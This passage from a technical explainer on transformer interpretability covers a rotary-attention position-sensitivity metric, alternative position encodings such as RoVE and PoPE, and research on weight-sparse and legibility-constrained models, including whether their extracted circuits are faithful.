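ρ = average of ‖P(δ)‖² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖², over δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, … up to the context length

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The distances double each time because the frequencies are spaced in a similar way. The changes of basis that leave a rotary head's behaviour the same also leave ρ the same.

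For a head with one plane, the ratio at distance δ is 2 − 2 cos(δω), provided W_Q or W_K treats both directions of the plane equally. With the 60° plane from the earlier example and distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the ratios are 1, 3, 3 and 3, so ρ is 2.5. If the plane turns by only 0.6° per token, ρ is about 0.002.

Induction heads match content at any distance, so they should have a low ρ. Bento measured induction on repeated random sequences in four models and calculated rank correlations across all heads.

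| Model | Parameters | Correlation of ρ with induction | Ten strongest induction heads lie in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | lowest 14% by ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

These are strong correlations for a single number computed without data, but ρ would be a poor way to find induction heads in a large model. The lowest 30% of Mistral's 1,024 heads is about 300 heads, most of which presumably do something else. Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. The correlations support "not sufficient" better than "necessary", since they show a tendency and don't rule out induction heads with a high ρ.

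Bento also stresses that ρ measures how much a head's scores can depend on position, not how much they do in practice. If ρ is exactly zero, the scores can't depend on distance for any input, at least over the distances tested. If ρ is high, position could still have little effect on the scores for real text, because the activations the head receives might have only small components in the directions where P(δ) is large. A low but nonzero ρ doesn't rule out a substantial effect, because real activations might be concentrated in the few directions where position matters.

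ρ also doesn't measure the value circuit, because it uses only the query and key matrices. The evidence so far comes from one extended abstract, accepted for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, which covers four models without bias terms.

### Designs that change the problem

Other position encodings change how much of the difficulty lies in the score and how much in the value path. The table gives a first-layer head's unscaled score at distance δ and what the head moves from the attended token, following the forms in *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026). In every row, x is the token embedding alone, and p in the first row is the position vector added to it.

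| Design | Score | Moved content |
|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | (x_i + p_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (x_j + p_j) | W_O W_V (x_j + p_j) |
| Bias for each distance | x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b(δ) | W_O W_V x_j |
| No encoding | x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j | W_O W_V x_j |
| Rotary | x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(δ) W_K x_j | W_O W_V x_j |
| Polar | Σ_m (query size)(key size) cos(δω_m) | W_O W_V x_j |
| Rotary values | x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(δ) W_K x_j | W_O R(δ) W_V x_j |

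A bias for each distance would be the easiest position encoding to read, because each head would have one token table and one list of numbers. But García-Castellanos and colleagues point out that this method requires the full table of scores for every pair of positions, which rules out the fast attention software that large models use.

#### Layers without position encoding

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models with no position encoding. The models remained competitive with standard ones across several datasets, model sizes and text lengths, and classifiers could recover absolute position from their activations. Haviv and colleagues suggest that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each one.

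The score is simple to analyse again, because each head has a single QK matrix, and in the first layer its token table applies at every distance. But any use of word order must go through the residual stream, where the model has built its own position signal with value circuits. To explain a previous-token head in such a model, an analyst would first have to find the earlier heads that produced the signal. With rotary encoding, much of the explanation is in the head's own weights and the known frequencies.

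#### Polar encodings

In the one-plane example, turning a token's key by 60° moved its preferred distance from 1 to 2. PoPE, a 2025 design by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, removes this interaction between content and position. As García-Castellanos and colleagues describe it, content sets only the sizes of the query and key in each plane, and position alone sets the angle. An analyst could then study separately which tokens match and at which distances, and multiply the two results within each plane.

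A size can't be negative, but a linear function of the residual vector takes both signs unless it is always zero, so the model has to compute the sizes with a nonlinear function. This makes attention scores harder to analyse, because no fixed matrix W_Qᵀ W_K then connects two tokens. A researcher could still calculate a first-layer table by running every token through that function. But in the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues, a score between two sums of features breaks up exactly into a sum over pairs of features, and that would no longer be true here.

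#### Rotary value embeddings

García-Castellanos and colleagues apply the rotation to values as well. Their method, RoVE, turns each value forward by its own position, averages the values with the usual attention weights, then turns the result back by the current position:

output at i = W_O R_iᵀ Σ_j a_ij R_j W_V x_j = Σ_j a_ij W_O R(δ) W_V x_j

The OV matrix now depends on distance, as the QK matrix does. Even when a text repeats one token, the head can write something different at each position.

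García-Castellanos and colleagues trained models with 124 and 354 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. In the larger model, RoVE lowered perplexity at that length only from 15.64 to 15.52, but it raised the average score on a set of few-shot tasks from 0.166 to 0.186. The difference in perplexity was much larger on longer texts. At 4,096 tokens, with a standard method for extending the context, perplexity was 18.4 with RoVE and 48.6 without it. They haven't established why. According to them, DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation for another reason. Its keys and values share one compressed vector, so rotating the keys also puts absolute position into the values, and rotating the output back makes that position relative.

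With RoVE, the single token table W_U W_O W_V W_E is no longer enough to describe a head, because each distance has its own table. A one-layer model with 12 heads and a window of 1,024 tokens would have 12,289 paths instead of 13. As on the QK side, these tables are combinations of a few fixed ones. A head of dimension 64 has 32 planes, so its tables can all be computed from 64 fixed tables, two per plane, and known sine and cosine waves. The value path is still linear when attention patterns are fixed.

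More seriously, the meaning of a value circuit can change with distance. A head that copies tokens through the 60° plane writes the same content with the opposite sign at distance 3, where the plane has turned by 180°, so it lowers the logits it raised at distance 0. The eigenvalue test for copying would give opposite results at the two distances. A head that copies through a slow plane would barely change over the same range.

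RoVE also removes some ambiguity by restricting the changes of basis that leave a head's behaviour the same. A change of basis between W_V and W_O must now leave every R(δ) unaffected, so only a rotation and a rescaling within each plane are allowed. An analyst could therefore measure how much content a head moves through its fast and slow planes, which is not well defined for ordinary value vectors. García-Castellanos and colleagues suggest analysing the errors one frequency band at a time, to test whether the rotation preserves the relationship between the QK and OV circuits at distances longer than those in training.

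## Models trained so that their circuits are easier to read

A few researchers change a model's design or training to make the finished model easier to read, whereas engineers usually choose attention designs for accuracy or speed. Grouped-query attention, for example, limits what a layer's heads can read, but only as a side effect of saving memory. Changes made for readability can give individual coordinates a fixed meaning and limit how many inputs each part uses. They can't restore every condition that made the two-token model solvable, because a useful language model needs several layers and usually MLPs.

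### Transformers that convert into programs

The early paper *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) took the strictest approach, training transformers that convert exactly into Python code. The residual stream starts with one block of coordinates for the token and another for its position, and every later module writes to its own new block. Each head selects one block to read for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A table of zeros and ones determines which keys match which queries, and the head attends only to the nearest matching position.

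The value circuit of such a head is trivial to read. It copies the chosen block into a new one, so W_O W_V contains one identity matrix and is zero everywhere else.

These choices are all-or-nothing, so ordinary training can't adjust them gradually. Friedman and colleagues trained a probability for each option and fixed the choices at the end. The models learned small tasks such as sorting a list, but the programs were long. The sorting program had 1,503 lines, or 635 after automatic simplification.

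The main obstacle was training, which couldn't find a correct program even though the constraints allowed one. Friedman and colleagues could hand-write a program that reverses a list of any length using two layers with one head each. Yet on lists of up to 16 symbols, trained models got only about 24% of the tokens right. When they set the attention choices and the MLP's inputs by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs out of three. When they also left any one of three attention components to training, accuracy fell to between 14% and 44%.

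### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a looser constraint. Their models resemble GPT-2, but nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

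The zeros in the weight matrices largely fix the basis inside a head, because most changes of basis would make them nonzero. This leaves little freedom beyond reordering and rescaling the coordinates, so it makes sense to study a single coordinate of a value vector, which Gao and colleagues call a value channel.

The models were also simplified in other ways. Most have heads of only 16 dimensions, a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and no position encoding. A separate table stores how often each token follows another, so the sparse weights don't have to. At many points, including the values, the model keeps only the largest quarter of its activations. This selection is nonlinear, so the value path is no longer exactly linear even when attention patterns are fixed.

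Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two completions. To extract a circuit, they replaced as many neurons and channels as possible with their average activations while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measured the circuit's size by counting the remaining connections. When a sparse model and a dense one had equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Deleting a circuit from the full sparse model made it much worse at the corresponding task.

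### A complete circuit for closing quotation marks

In one task, the model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Call its activation d. A second neuron, with activation t, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
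2. In a later layer, a head reads d into a key channel and t into a value channel.
3. The query at the last token is constant, so the head attends to wherever d is large.
4. The head copies t to the last token, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

With constants c and w, the head writes

w Σ_j a_j t_j, where a_j = exp(c d_j) / Σ_k exp(c d_k)

If c d is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens, the mark gets 98% of the attention and the output is close to w t. This is nearly as simple as the worked two-token example, although it comes from a trained model with many layers.

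The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A value channel detects opening brackets, and a head averages that channel's value over the preceding text to estimate the nesting depth. A second head compares the average with a threshold. The channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217. Still, the description correctly predicted that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, because a longer list dilutes the average.

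The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they lose that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. The team also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both ability and readability, but a larger model takes more compute to train.

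A less demanding option is to limit how many neurons are active, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most 8 are active for each token. A dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons to reach the same loss. They compared the two models by having a language model describe what activated each neuron, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, where guessing would give 50%.

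This design does not make the value path easier to read, because the attention heads are ordinary and the published circuits contain only neurons. Special training may also be less necessary for neurons than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons in standard language models are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoder features.

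### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit that performs a task might still work differently from the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments on three tasks in English. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but several of the circuits did not accurately reflect how the model worked.

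One mistake concerned the value path. In a task about matching "he" or "she" to a name, the full model has a head that attends from the last token to the name. The extracted circuit contains none of that head's query or key channels, so it attends equally to every token. It still works because its value channels respond almost only to names, so the average over all tokens carries the name's gender. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the value circuit selects the name, when the full model selects it through attention.

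Drori also extracted a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. In a third test, every prompt used for extraction named a man and a woman, so a circuit could find the first person's gender by taking the opposite of the second's. Many extracted circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on these same-gender prompts.

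Drori set deleted activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may be more faithful. With averages, however, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Drori attributes this to the extraction method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. A commenter on the post recommends deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets instead, as researchers already do when decomposing the weights of ordinary models.

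In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of extracting circuits. They set one nonzero weight to zero, found where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse model had rules that passed reliably. In a pair of models trained on stories, 9.6% did in the sparse model and 1.5% in its dense counterpart.

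Sparse training therefore seems to make weights easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short explanation. The test also covered only MLP weights and was about when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Giving value channels a fixed meaning

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changed the value path directly. In the simpler of his two designs, each value passes through a sigmoid, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

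v_j = σ(W_V x_j)

Oskin reads each channel as the degree to which some feature is present at a token. The sigmoid acts on each coordinate separately, so mixing the coordinates would now change the head's behaviour, and each channel has its own meaning. His second design computes two sets of these numbers, A and B, and uses A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B") as the values. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the values the head can move are 0.18 and 0.72.

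W_O remains unrestricted. Oskin first tried forcing each head's output to correspond to vocabulary tokens, but the heads learned to write each token's overall frequency, regardless of the input.

The sigmoid makes a single channel easier to read, but it also makes the paths through it harder to separate. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, W_O W_V no longer describes the head. In the two-token model, each token's value term would merge with its position's value term, leaving four output terms instead of six. In deeper models, multiplying the matrices of two heads would no longer produce a virtual head.

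Two training penalties encourage values that are easy to read. One pushes values towards 0, and the other pushes them towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. In an ordinary head, training could reduce the first penalty just by shrinking the values and enlarging W_O to compensate, but a sigmoid prevents this.

#### How legible the channels are

Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters on web text. He counts a channel as selective if it varies across tokens and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of them. The table shows the results for some of his models. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BLiMP tests grammar.

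| Value design | Penalties | Selective channels | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Not defined | 25.4% | 109.4 | 80.7% |
| Sigmoid in half the heads | Both | 57% | 25.7% | 112.5 | 80.7% |
| Sigmoid in all heads | Both | 59% | 23.1% | 146.2 | 80.3% |
| Logical values in half the heads | Towards 0 | 60% | 27.3% | 94.4 | 79.8% |
| Logical values in all heads | Towards 0 or 1 | 56% | 23.7% | 144.4 | 80.4% |

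Some of the selective channels are for abstract nouns, business topics and groups of people, and selective channels are most common in the deeper layers. But only about half of those Oskin inspected had a clear meaning. If the same share holds for the rest, channels with a clear meaning would make up between a fifth and a third of all the channels in his designs.

The measure is also lenient. With a sigmoid in every head and both penalties, only 0.1% of values exceed 0.9. A channel that was fully on for one token in a thousand and off for the rest would have a variance of 0.001, below Oskin's minimum of 0.003. Much of the variation in these selective channels must therefore come from values too low to clearly mean "present". Standard heads have no comparable score because their values are unbounded. Oskin also names channels based on the texts that activate them most, and leaves testing the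 effects of editing a named unit to future work.

#### Whether the legibility is free

Oskin describes the models' quality as equal to the standard model's, as far as one training run per design can show. The table supports this for models with half their heads changed. When all the heads were changed, LAMBADA accuracy was lower and perplexity was 18% to 92% higher than the standard model's under every combination of penalties. This could be because the standard run was unusually lucky or because changing all the heads reduces quality.

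Oskin also combined logical values with an MLP made of similar logical units. After one pass through the training data, two versions of this model had LAMBADA perplexity at most 6% above the standard model's. After a second pass, the gap was 21% to 26%. The combination also made attention harder to read. Only 30–35% of value channels were selective, and most channels in the early layers were constant. In his main example, the model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". MLP units contribute most to that prediction, so we can learn little about the value circuits from this example.

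Replacing only some of the heads can also make training unstable. A model with nine sigmoid heads and three ordinary heads per layer failed to train because the ordinary heads took over functions the sigmoid heads couldn't perform, and the ordinary heads' outputs grew uncontrollably.

### Whether large models compute the same way

Even a fully legible small model may work differently from the large models that people use. OpenAI's researchers accept that weight-sparse training is unlikely to produce a frontier model. In the announcement of their paper, they say their main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Gao adds, in a comment titled *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that the team accepts the downside of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits. The hope is that sparse and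 dense models share recurring circuit patterns, so that researchers could use a catalogue from one to decide what to look for in the other.

There is some evidence for this. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists, as expected from the sparse model's bracket circuit. Sparse and dense models also predict mostly the same tokens poorly, although they can do so for different reasons.

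The most direct test linked a sparse model to an existing four-layer dense model. Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. The training also rewarded good predictions when a run started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

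These edits show that the dense model has a usable direction for each feature, but not that it computes the feature with the same heads and connections as the sparse model. The sparse model had also been trained to match the dense one. Korznikov and colleagues' work has a similar limit. They trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons, but a dense model trained in the usual way need not be a compressed version of any sparse one.

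Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. There is also reason to expect value circuits to differ between their sparse models and rotary models. Most of the sparse models have no position encoding, so they have to carry position information in the residual stream, whereas rotary models can measure distances in their QK circuits.
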